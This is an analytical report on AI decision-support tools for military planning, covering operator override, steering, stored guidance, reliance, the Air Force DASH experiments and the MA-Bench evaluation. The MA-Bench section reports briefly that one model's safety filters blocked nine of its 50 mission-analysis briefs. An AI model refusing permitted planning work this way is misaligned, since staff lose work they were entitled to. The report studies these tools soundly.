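# Human override and stored operator guidance in AI tools for military planning

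## How AI planning tools work and where the operator enters

AI planning tools help a military staff work out how to carry out a mission. A typical tool proposes several plans, predicts how each would turn out and ranks them, but a person makes the decision, which makes it a decision-support tool. Such tools existed before the current wave of AI. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) reviews systems that apply doctrine and expert knowledge as explicit rules, systems that learn directly from data, and the large language models that researchers have recently used to draft whole plans.

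An operator (the planner, staff officer or commander who works with the tool) can steer the tool by telling it what sort of plan to look for, or override it by replacing its ranking with their own judgement. Some tools also keep these instructions and corrections as stored guidance and apply them again when a later situation looks similar. Whether these features leave the operator in control depends on what each one changes, and on whether people follow the tool when it is right and not when it is wrong.

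### The planning process

The US Army plans using the military decision-making process (MDMP), which starts when a headquarters receives a mission and ends with a written order. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) sets out its seven steps. Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a force of a few thousand soldiers, to cross a river within 36 hours and hold the far bank for the units behind it. A town to the north has a bridge. The banks to the south are low, and engineers could lay a floating bridge there. The brigade's staff would work as follows.

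1. Receipt of mission: the staff alert everyone who will take part, decide how many of the 36 hours they can spend on planning, and collect maps and documents on the river.
2. Mission analysis: they separate facts (the brigade has one floating bridge) from assumptions (the enemy's reserve needs four hours to reach the river) and write a mission statement.
3. Course of action development: they draft candidate plans.
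4. Course of action analysis, or wargaming: they play each plan through in sequence against the enemy's likely replies, and change it where it fails.
5. Course of action comparison: they set the surviving plans side by side.
6. Course of action approval: the commander picks a plan, amends one or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production: the staff turn the chosen plan into an order for the brigade's own units and its neighbours.

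A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan that states which units do what, where, when and for what purpose. In the northern COA, one battalion seizes the town bridge at midnight so that the tanks can cross before dawn. In the southern COA, engineers lay the floating bridge while artillery fire near the town distracts the enemy. The staff screen out any COA that the brigade cannot carry out with the time, space and resources it has, so they would immediately reject a plan that needs a second floating bridge.

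In course of action (COA) comparison, staff judge the plans by the same criteria. Suppose they score each plan out of ten for speed and for low losses, giving the northern plan 9 and 4 and the southern plan 5 and 8. If speed counts double, the northern plan wins by 22 points to 18. If low losses count double, the southern plan wins by 21 to 17. The scores are the same in both cases, so the weights decide which plan wins, and this is also true when software does the calculation.

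The weights are based on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and how things should stand when it ends. It lets subordinates act sensibly when the plan breaks down. Here the commander might want the division to cross the river by the second morning and leave the town's bridge standing for its residents. The condition about the bridge is hard to score, and a tool that counts only hours and losses may give its top rank to a plan that wrecks the bridge.

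Every plan also depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do. Park and colleagues stress the "intelligence preparation of the battlefield", the study of terrain and enemy that produces a list of the enemy's likely COAs, because any error in that forecast carries over into the plan. If the forecast misses an enemy reserve already waiting on the southern bank, the southern plan will fail however carefully it was scored.

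This work takes days or weeks by hand. Kase and colleagues also complain that its assumptions are rigid and that, when they wrote, guidance from AI had no role in it.

### The four parts of a planning tool

Planning tools differ considerably in their internal design, but most link a generator of options to an evaluator and then to an interface. Some also have a memory.

The generator produces the courses of action (COAs). It may assemble them from rules, search through combinations of units and routes, or prompt a large language model, as the research prototype COA-GPT does. Generators rarely have trouble producing enough COAs. In the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, two vendors' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into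 Battle Management*). No staff will read 300 plans, so the ranking largely determines which ones they look at.

The evaluator ranks the options by giving each a score or a predicted outcome. It can use rules, such as a deduction for any crossing site within range of known enemy artillery. An officer can read such a rule and dispute it. The evaluator can also simulate the plan. OneSAF, which Kase and colleagues call the Army's most recognised wargaming platform, models soldiers, tanks and helicopters in detail, but it is costly to set up, and even experienced soldiers need a lot of training to run it. A language model can assess a plan in seconds, but the assessment will read well whether or not the reasoning is sound. Park and colleagues raise the related concern that people cannot easily see why a system that learns directly from data produced a given output, which is a serious defect when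 a commander has to justify the decision.

None of these methods removes the uncertainty of war. Kase and colleagues point out that AI has succeeded at chess and Go, where the players can see the whole board, whereas a military staff works with information that is incomplete, uncertain and sometimes planted by the enemy. The tool's score of 0.81 out of 1 for the northern plan may look exact, but it depends on assumptions such as the four hours for the enemy's reserve.

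The interface shows the operator the map, the list of options, their scores and perhaps some reasons, and provides controls for changing any of these. Kase and colleagues want it to show a small set of the best and nearly best options, with explanations and estimates of what each side will do next. This is sensible, because an officer who sees only the top-ranked plan has little to compare it with and so little basis for objecting to it.

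If a tool has a memory, it stores past situations together with what operators did about them. The oldest technique for using such a record is case-based reasoning, in which the software retrieves a similar past problem and adapts its solution. Park and colleagues cite an early example from command-and-control training. Kase and colleagues propose a future interface that would track where soldiers look and which options they choose, so that the AI can learn from them without adding to their workload. Soldiers would then guide the tool without intending to, and perhaps without noticing.

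### Where the operator acts

Operators can act on this chain before the generator runs, after the evaluator has scored the options, and through what the memory holds.

The operator steers the tool before it generates COAs. The brigade's planner might tell it to propose only night crossings that keep all fighting out of the town. This changes which COAs the tool lists, but a COA is no better or worse because the planner asked for it, and the planner still has to judge each one.

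An override comes after evaluation. For example, the tool ranks the northern plan first, but the operations officer puts the southern plan first because a patrol has just reported mines on the town bridge. The override settles that decision but doesn't necessarily change anything inside the tool. If nobody enters the patrol's report, the tool will rank the northern plan first again an hour later. An override also cannot supply a good plan that the generator never produced, so an officer who can reject every option on the screen may still be choosing from a poor set.

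Stored guidance affects later plans through the tool's memory. Three weeks later, a different brigade comes to a different river, and the tool ranks every crossing by a town bridge lower because it has stored the earlier correction. This may be useful, but it may also be a mistake, since mines on one bridge are weak evidence about the next. The officers at the second river did not make the judgement that now affects their ranking, and they have no reason to question it unless the interface shows it to them.

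In practice, overriding a tool and steering it happen together. A commander who rejects both courses of action and tells the staff to look further south is doing the two at once. The distinction still matters to anyone who designs or buys a tool, because a promise that people can always override it does not cover their ability to steer it.

### Relying on the tool

A control only gives operators an opportunity to intervene, which they can use well or badly. Appropriate reliance means accepting the tool's output when it is sound and rejecting it when it is not. Over-reliance means accepting unsound output, as when the staff send the tanks towards a mined bridge because that plan scored highest. Under-reliance means rejecting sound output. If the bridge is clear and the staff reject the northern plan because they distrust computers, they lose hours, and people may die because of the delay.

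One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. An officer might read the patrol's report and still go with the 0.81, or never ask about mines because the screen shows no warning about them. Requiring a human to check the output does not cure either habit. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues in the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that there is little reason to think people who double-check an AI's work can catch every mistake. She was speaking of generative AI in military decision-making generally, but her point applies with some force to a staff facing a deadline and a long list of plans.

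Reliance is also hard to measure. A staff may never override its tool because the tool is excellent or because the staff has a habit of deferring to it, and the count of overrides is zero either way. Results in the field do not settle the question, because a brigade that crosses a river using one plan cannot learn how another plan would have gone.

### Tools in use and on trial in late 2026

The Maven Smart System is the most widely used American system in this area, though it is known for targeting rather than for planning river crossings. It merges intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. The US government owns the platform and the software company Palantir develops it, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Parts of it already resemble the chain above. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as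 a core military system*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes public demonstrations by Palantir in which a recommender proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target. In September 2026 ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that Maven was expanding into force disposition, modelling and simulation, which brings it closer to planning.

Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the 2024 contract for Maven covered thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March, which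 is below Mazol's January figure, so it was either out of date or based on a different measure. A licence that took effect on 1 October opened Maven to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, and Terrill reports that some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer.

Maven's formal status is less clear. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record", which brings stable, long-term funding, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. His letter also moved oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and gave future contracting to the Army, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered, and the Pentagon does not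 appear to have announced its completion. Program-of-record status concerns funding and management, and is not evidence that Maven's recommendations are good.

Thunderforge is closer to a full planning tool, but much less mature. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave the company Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted software that could summarise large volumes of information, draft plans and orders, wargame COAs automatically and compare their advantages and risks. That covers most of the work between mission analysis and the written order. The commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first. The Indo-Pacific command tried some of it in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, and IEEE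 Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* afterwards called the project experimental and still in its early stages. In May 2026, *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026) reported a much larger contract for the company, covering data analysis and decision support in general. The new contract shows that the Pentagon wants more of Scale AI's software, but it is not evidence that Thunderforge passed its trial.

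Vendors' claims go well beyond this record. Scale AI's *Decision-Ready AI* advertises mission analysis that is 36% faster, and *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored download from the company, links the figure to Thunderforge. *Media Monitor* (2026), an aggregator's item about the same material, credits the figure to independent tests in which quality matched or beat that of control groups, but does not name the testing organisation. The figure needs verification until someone publishes the test, including its tasks and the number of teams. Even if confirmed, it would not show whether the planners caught the tool's errors. Other claims concern future capabilities. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a Scale AI blog post, write that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to test COAs.

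Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That figure measures output, but it doesn't show how many recommendations officers rejected or whether they rejected the right ones.

The public record on human control consists mostly of assurances. Newsmax reports that Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. According to The Maritime Executive's *Indo Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning*, Thunderforge's developers say its agents will always operate under human oversight. These assurances could describe quite different arrangements. Scale AI speaks of keeping humans "on the loop", which usually means that a person watches the software and can step in, whereas a person "in the loop" must approve each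 action before it happens.

Very little public information exists about the override and memory functions of fielded systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that government and industry now share more about Maven than ever, including video demonstrations. But Park and colleagues find that secrecy makes the technical maturity of COA systems hard to judge, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls most public discussion of how the military might apply decision-support systems vague. The closest thing to a public claim about memory is Scale AI's statement that its Donovan platform "learns how your organization thinks and decides". The company doesn't explain how. The statement could mean that the software looks things up in a unit's own documents, that engineers retrain a model on those documents, or that the tool stores officers' past corrections.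 An officer would need a different way to find and remove a bad lesson in each case.

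## Deciding which planning work to give the tool

A headquarters that adopts a planning tool has to decide which planning steps to give the tool and how much staff time to reserve for checking its output. These decisions depend on each other, because a tool that drafts plans in seconds saves little time if the staff need all afternoon to check them. If the staff skip the check, they leave more of the decision to the tool than they meant to.

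Users disagree about which planning work to give the tool. In US Air Force experiments, software produced options much faster than people and, in one case, with far fewer errors. An Army brigade that used AI in most of its staff work kept it out of course of action (COA) development.

### The Air Force experiments

The Air Force held three Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas in 2025. In each sprint, military operators in a simulated battle tried prototype software for one narrow part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight.

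DASH-1, in April, dealt with deciding which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, are possible, permissible and desirable for a given object on the battlefield. Battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported that average decision time fell to a seventh and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on a par with people's. But the crews always used the software second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Having half of the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

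DASH-2, in July, was about choosing a weapon system for a given target. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that an algorithm generated ten COAs in roughly eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. He added that the machine's COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said, the software might choose an infrared-guided weapon without considering that the sky was cloudy.

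The official account was more favorable. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and said that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Without that change, about three in ten of the software's recommendations in the experiment were invalid.

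An error rate equal to people's is also less reassuring when the software produces far more options. At a 30% error rate, there is about one bad option to find among three written by a crew, but there are 90 among 300 written by software.

The speed figures do not agree either. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the gain was sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). An airman who took part said the unaided task took about ten minutes. Some of these figures may measure the software's response time and others the time a crew took to decide. A buyer should ask when each measurement began and ended.

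DASH-3, in September, came closest to planning as a staff would understand it. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain, and software from seven teams, produced sequences of actions for problems such as a long-range strike or rebasing aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best system's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the software less than one.

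This is the best published result in favour of letting software generate COAs, but it compares the best of several systems (97%) with the people's options as a whole (48%). That comparison would favour the software even if the average tool were no better than the average crew. The Air Force has not given the other systems' scores or the best crew's.

The conditions were also hard on the people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund explained that the problems deliberately went beyond the operators' normal training and that the organisers kept them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which many of the people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company that scored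 97% had put all its data into a consistent form beforehand, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance. A staff in the field would have to find time for that work, which the sub-minute figure presumably excludes.

The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, which had led the software into errors in DASH-2. The organisers introduced weather effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The 97% figure therefore does not show that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons away from clouds.

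It is also unclear who judged viability, by what standard, and whether the judges knew which COAs came from software. The Air Force does not appear to have published a full study of any of the three experiments. The public results do not include the figure that would be most useful to a buyer, which is how often operators accepted an unsound option or rejected a sound one. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating COAs was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

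The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with an experiment that combined several tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that decisions were again much faster, though the analysis was still under way. In July it ran another sprint on target recommendations and rapid COAs, described in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Several experiments now support the claim that the tools speed up decisions, but the claim that software writes better COAs than people still depends mainly on DASH-3.

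### How much output a staff can check

DASH-2 was the experiment in which each of two vendors produced about 300 options per problem, for some 20 problems, in an hour. Suppose an officer gives each option 30 seconds:

300 options × 30 seconds = 9,000 seconds = 150 minutes

At 30 seconds per option, the officer would need two and a half hours to check the 300 options for one problem. Checking the options for all 20 problems would take 50 hours, though the software produced them in one hour. If the problems arrive evenly, a new one comes every three minutes, so the officer can look at only six of the 300 options before the next problem arrives.

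Someone might be able to check whether a weapon suits a target in thirty seconds, but checking a brigade's plan takes much longer because they have to trace the routes, add up the timings and consider what the enemy would do. Reviewing ten such plans at 15 minutes each takes 150 minutes.

So something has to cut the list before an officer sees it, and the software's own ranking can do this. If the screen shows only the top three, the software has already rejected 297 options, or 99% of them, before the officer's review begins. The arrangement still looks like sensible human review, because the officer can check the remaining three in a minute and a half.

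Whoever sets that filter makes much of the decision. That may be the programmer who turned "commander's intent" into numbers, the staff officer who chose the weights, or the vendor, if the staff kept the default settings.

In the earlier river crossing example, the tool generates 300 plans and sorts them by speed and expected losses. Small variations on a high-scoring plan also score highly, so the top three may all use the town bridge, half an hour apart. The commander wants that bridge left standing, but all three plans would then involve fighting over it. The commander can reject all three, but cannot choose a good southern crossing ranked 40th without knowing it exists.

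A short list does not guarantee sound options either. If 70% of the options are sound and the filter picks three without regard to soundness, the chance that at least one of the three is unsound is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. At 90% sound it is 27%, and at 97% it is 9%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which they often won't be. Software that ignores cloud will make the same mistake in every infrared option, so an officer can't detect it by comparing those options and needs a weather report from outside the tool.

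The time available for review should determine how many options the tool shows. Under the Army's rule of thumb, a headquarters may use a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units, so a brigade with 36 hours has 12 for its own planning. If the staff can spare 90 minutes to check courses of action, and a proper check takes 15, the tool should show them six. Those six should differ in kind, and the staff should be able to see which rule removed the others. They could also read a few rejected plans picked at random, which is a quick way to check whether the filter is removing good ones.

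### The brigade that planned by hand

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI throughout its staff during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on the staff, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, described it for West Point's Modern War Institute. One tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and another drafted parts of the mission analysis. The plans officer then talked through the scheme of manoeuvre for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. Within half an hour, AI had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. It also produced timelines, follow-up orders and awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

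The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains consider much faster than most brigades manage in such an exercise. But the plans officer never asked the AI for a course of action. He worked out the concepts by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer.

Discussing the same exercise with reporters, the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that large language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are not good at developing courses of action (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*). The captains give a different reason, which is that they regard this work as a matter of command judgement, in which the headquarters decides where to mass its forces and how much risk to accept.

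The difference matters to a buyer because Bell's objection concerns what the software can do, and a tool with a proper terrain model might meet it. The captains would object however much the software improved, because they think an officer who did not build the plan has given up part of the job. Neither objection comes from a comparison, since the brigade did not run AI-written COAs against its own.

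In the drafting work, the captains saw wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance), invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as already checked. The account would not include errors that everyone missed, so it can't be used to calculate the share that were caught. Still, the staff had a good standard to check against, because they had just made the plan themselves and knew what the order was supposed to contain.

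Bell said that AI support for mission analysis and orders left the brigade more time for wargaming. This use of the saved time matters more for operator control than the 23 hours, because a headquarters can just as easily use a faster draft to justify a shorter deadline.

### Trials at the staff colleges

At the Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students carried out a mission analysis in the usual way while two students did the same work with AI agents. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) reports that the 14 students took about five hours and the two took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. That is roughly 70 person-hours compared with four.

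Weist and Kepley rated the AI brief as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on visuals. The intelligence section scored only 30%, because the agents could describe a map overlay in words but could not draw it. The brief also lacked items such as risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attribute to gaps in the agents' instructions. Equivalence is an awkward measure because it treats the students' work as the right answer, so a tool loses marks for including something the students missed and gains them for repeating the students' mistakes. Weist and Kepley also name no outside raters, and one trial with 16 students provides only limited evidence.

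The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model during four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) used surveys and usage data to show that students used it mostly in mission analysis. The minority who used it in later steps reported better answers, perhaps because these persistent users had become good at prompting. Students also used it more outside their own field. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner.

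This is a natural way to use such a tool, but it means that the people who ask the most questions are the least able to check the replies. The same difficulty came up in DASH-2. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the exercise had made him think of space assets where he would normally have sent an aircraft, but that he lacked the training to make full use of them. A staff can gain from such suggestions if a specialist in that field checks them. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed checkpoints at which the team must consult the AI, including COA comparison and risk assessment. Those would increase use, but requiring the team only to look at the AI's answer does not make anyone test it.

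A team that lets an AI tool write the first plan may be slow to notice the plan's flaws, as happened in an Army War College wargame in July 2025. The team had access to Scale AI's Donovan platform, running the model GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the players from using it at first, but once they allowed it, the players immediately asked it for a plan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw 30 minutes into the game, and one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

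Wilcox and Metcalf's remedy is for planners to think about a problem before they put it to the AI, so that they have something of their own to compare its answer with. They call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the remedy does not depend on the model. Experiments on automation bias address the underlying behaviour more directly than one wargame can.

### Why the results differ

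Much of the disagreement disappears when the tasks are considered separately. A DASH-2 "solution" matched weapons to a target, which would be one line in a brigade's plan. DASH-3 problems were larger, but they came with spreadsheets of data such as a missile's probability of defeating a given target. A brigade's defensive plan depends on information that no spreadsheet contains, such as how a particular hill looks to the enemy and how tired a battalion is.

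The tools differed as well. The DASH teams built software for one function, and the best DASH-3 team prepared its data by hand. The brigade and the colleges mostly used general language models that they had supplied with doctrine and orders. Bell's complaint about three-dimensional space concerns these general models and is little evidence about software that calculates routes and fuel.

Each group measured something different. The Air Force measured the number of options, the time taken and the share of COAs that were valid. The brigade judged its tool by how quickly it could issue orders and whether its defence held. Weist and Kepley measured how closely the output resembled the students' work, and the War College observed how people behaved. A tool could do well in DASH-3 and still mislead the War College's players, because the share of valid COAs does not show how people will treat an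 invalid one.

### What current models leave out

The college trials used models from 2025 or earlier. The best public evidence on whether newer models still have the problem comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on mission analysis. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory staff documents. Each model had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model then marked the briefs against 1,257 pass/fail items written by the experts.

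The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models, briefs contained 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that needed several documents, and 33% of those that the planner had to infer. Letting the models reason for longer made no consistent difference.

The results by planning task are more useful to someone dividing up the work:

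| Part of mission analysis | Required points that the models included |
|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Risk | 46% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Objectives and criteria for judging COAs | 39% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander needs | 31% |

The models did best at carrying forward what the documents said and worst at anticipating what the commander would need to decide. Their 39% on criteria for judging COAs is a particular concern, because those criteria are used to cut 300 plans to three. Even at 72% on limits, such as an order to keep a bridge standing, they left out more than a quarter of the required points.

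About 60% of the failures were plain omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. One brief had three citations to the paragraph that named seven partner governments, but its text mentioned only "willing regional partners". An officer who checked the citations would have found nothing wrong. Careful reading is therefore a poor way to check a draft. The staff need their own list of essential points before they open it, so that they can look for what is missing.

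The briefs also contained active mistakes, about four each on average. In handling known facts, the models made 44% of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as established. Safety filters also cut off nine of the 50 briefs by Claude Fable 5.1, including all of its briefs for one crisis. A headquarters should find out before an operation whether its tool's filters will block the work.

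Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human staffs to compare these scores with, and a tired staff might also miss many of the 1,257 items. Four trained planners who marked a sample agreed with each other only moderately, and the marking model agreed with their majority 78% of the time. Most of the team works for Scale AI, which sells planning software. Meta, which makes the winning model, Muse Spark, is an investor in Scale AI. A second marking model, from Google, also ranked Muse Spark first, so bias in the marking model is unlikely to explain its win. *MA-Bench* stops before COA development, so it does not test Bell's view of that step.

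### Matching the review to the step

A tool is easiest to supervise when the staff already have something to check its work against, such as the division's order or a plan they made themselves, and hardest when a proper check would mean doing the planning again. The table applies this to the seven steps of the military decision-making process.

| Step | For automating it | Against | Review it needs |
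|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Quick extraction of tasks and deadlines; an earlier warning to subordinate units | A missed task affects every later step | One officer reads the original order in full and compares |
| Mission analysis | Fast drafts; help outside the staff's own expertise | Omissions; unconfirmed reports treated as facts | Staff list the essential points first; specialists check their own fields |
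| COA development | Many options in seconds; unfamiliar assets come into view | A first plan can anchor the staff; the filter hides options; doubts about terrain | Staff sketch a concept first, check each COA shown and sample the rejected ones |
| Wargaming | More replies tested; awkward questions at little cost | The result depends on assumptions about the enemy | Intelligence officer checks the assumptions; staff change them and run it again |
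| COA comparison | Consistent arithmetic across many plans | The criteria and weights decide the winner | Commander sets both before seeing any scores |
| COA approval | Help with preparing the briefing | The commander answers for the risk | Commander decides in person, with time to reject every option |
| Orders production | Large savings in drafting; an agreed plan to check against | Wrong units, invented names and faulty timings | A named officer checks each product against the plan and recalculates times |

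## Steering the options a system generates

A staff that wants to control course of action (COA) development can still use software for it by specifying what sort of plan to build. The planner at the river crossing might draw the southern crossing as an arrow, forbid any fighting in the town, or type a sentence about keeping losses low. The algorithm that turns this input into plans may fail to follow the instruction, apply it where the planner did not intend, or satisfy its wording but miss its purpose.

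Some of the most useful designs are more than 20 years old. Their builders explained how the algorithms worked and tested some of the designs with experienced officers. Few vendors of current tools have done this publicly.

### Sketching a concept

An officer using CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, drew the main idea of a plan and left the software to work out the details. Development began in 1996, according to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016). *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET's algorithm.

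The officer entered an electronic version of the sketch and written statement that Army staffs already produce. It listed the units on both sides, the usable routes, between two and 20 high-level tasks, and the timing between those tasks. For the river crossing, the tasks might be to suppress the town with artillery, lay the floating bridge and seize the far bank, with the artillery starting 30 minutes before the assault. CADET then repeated a short cycle:

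1. It picked the most important and most constrained tasks and split them into smaller ones, using rules that captured expert knowledge. Laying the bridge might become moving the engineers up, guarding the bank and bringing fuel forward.
2. It assigned the new tasks to units, set their times and found routes.
3. It estimated losses and supplies used.
4. It added the enemy's likely reaction to an action and a countermeasure to that reaction, and went no further, because anything beyond that was too uncertain to be worth planning.

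Each cycle added 10 to 20 activities, about 5% of a finished plan. The whole process took about 20 seconds on a laptop and could produce 500 detailed actions.

Officers could stop CADET after each cycle and change the plan before it continued. Kott and colleagues found that users typically did this only a few times before they were confident enough in the tool to let it run to the end. A control used this way does little to keep people in charge after they have learned the tool.

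When a sketch could not work, CADET finished the plan anyway, highlighted the conflicts and left the officer to decide what to do about them. Many planning programs would instead go back and try something else. Kott and colleagues chose CADET's approach because officers often knew a way round the problem or were willing to accept the risk. For example, if the floating bridge would arrive 20 minutes late, the commander might delay the assault. A tool that moved the crossing to the town bridge without flagging the change would have produced a workable plan, but it would have discarded the commander's idea.

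CADET could still follow a sketch too literally. Ground and colleagues found that when users said two attacks should start at the same time, they usually meant the first contact with the enemy, and rarely the moment when the units began to move. If one battalion has 5 km to cover and the other has 15 km, setting off together would bring them into contact at different times and ruin the attack. The developers therefore gave each type of task an "anchor point". For seizing an area, it was the first movement inside that area. They also warned that officers from another country might expect a different anchor point.

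When an officer left details out of a sketch, CADET filled in most of them with default values, so the officer was usually accepting a choice the programmer had made.

Kott and colleagues tested CADET by asking nine officers, most of them on active duty, to grade plans without knowing how they had been made. The plans covered five brigade attacks from past Army exercises. For each attack, a human staff had written a synchronization matrix, a large timetable of what each part of the force does. CADET produced its own matrix from the same sketch, and a retired officer changed or deleted 2–3% of the entries. The researchers also made disguised copies, formatting some human plans to look machine-made and adding human-looking spelling mistakes to some CADET plans.

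Each officer graded four plans out of ten, with 5 standing for typical Army work. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saved time without loss of quality, but the sample is too small for that. Nine officers grading four plans each gives 36 evaluations. If half were of CADET's plans, the margin of error on the difference is roughly:

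1.96 × 2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 1.3 points

CADET's plans could therefore have been 1.5 points worse on average, or 1.1 points better. The time saving is much clearer. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, excluding the time needed to enter the sketch, while the researchers estimated 16 for a human staff. Both sides' plans began with the same human sketches, so the experiment compared how well people and software fill in a concept but could not show which of them thinks of better concepts.

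### Setting hard constraints

A hard constraint removes every plan that breaks it. Suppose the brigade has three crossing sites, two possible start times and two battalions that could lead, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 basic plans. Requiring a night crossing leaves six. A rule against fighting in the town removes the town bridge and leaves four.

The second rule shows how a constraint can exclude more plans than intended. The commander wanted to spare the town, but the software may have stored the rule as a ban on any route through it. If the enemy pulls out, the brigade could cross the town bridge without fighting, but the tool would still not list that plan. Too many constraints can also leave no plans at all, which is easier to notice than the absence of the best plan from a list of four.

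In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe a tool of the same name from the early 2000s that was unusually open in how it handled constraints. Weasel listed courses of action that the enemy might adopt, so that planners could test their own plans against them. The analyst entered the enemy's mission, units and likely positions, and Weasel produced every arrangement of those units that fitted the constraints. The algorithm was simple but more systematic than most people are when there are many combinations.

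Weasel had two sets of rules about enemy behaviour. The analyst could use a checkbox to switch "soft" rules on or off, such as the rule that the enemy would cover every avenue of approach (a corridor through which troops can move). The analyst could read the "hard" rules but not change them, because Hayes and colleagues regarded them as fixed. Some were definitions, and others described manoeuvres that an enemy could not easily alter without long preparation or danger to its own units. This is a good way to use soft rules, because an analyst who doubts one can switch it off, run the tool again and immediately see which enemy plans depended on it. The hard rules are riskier because a real enemy can break them.

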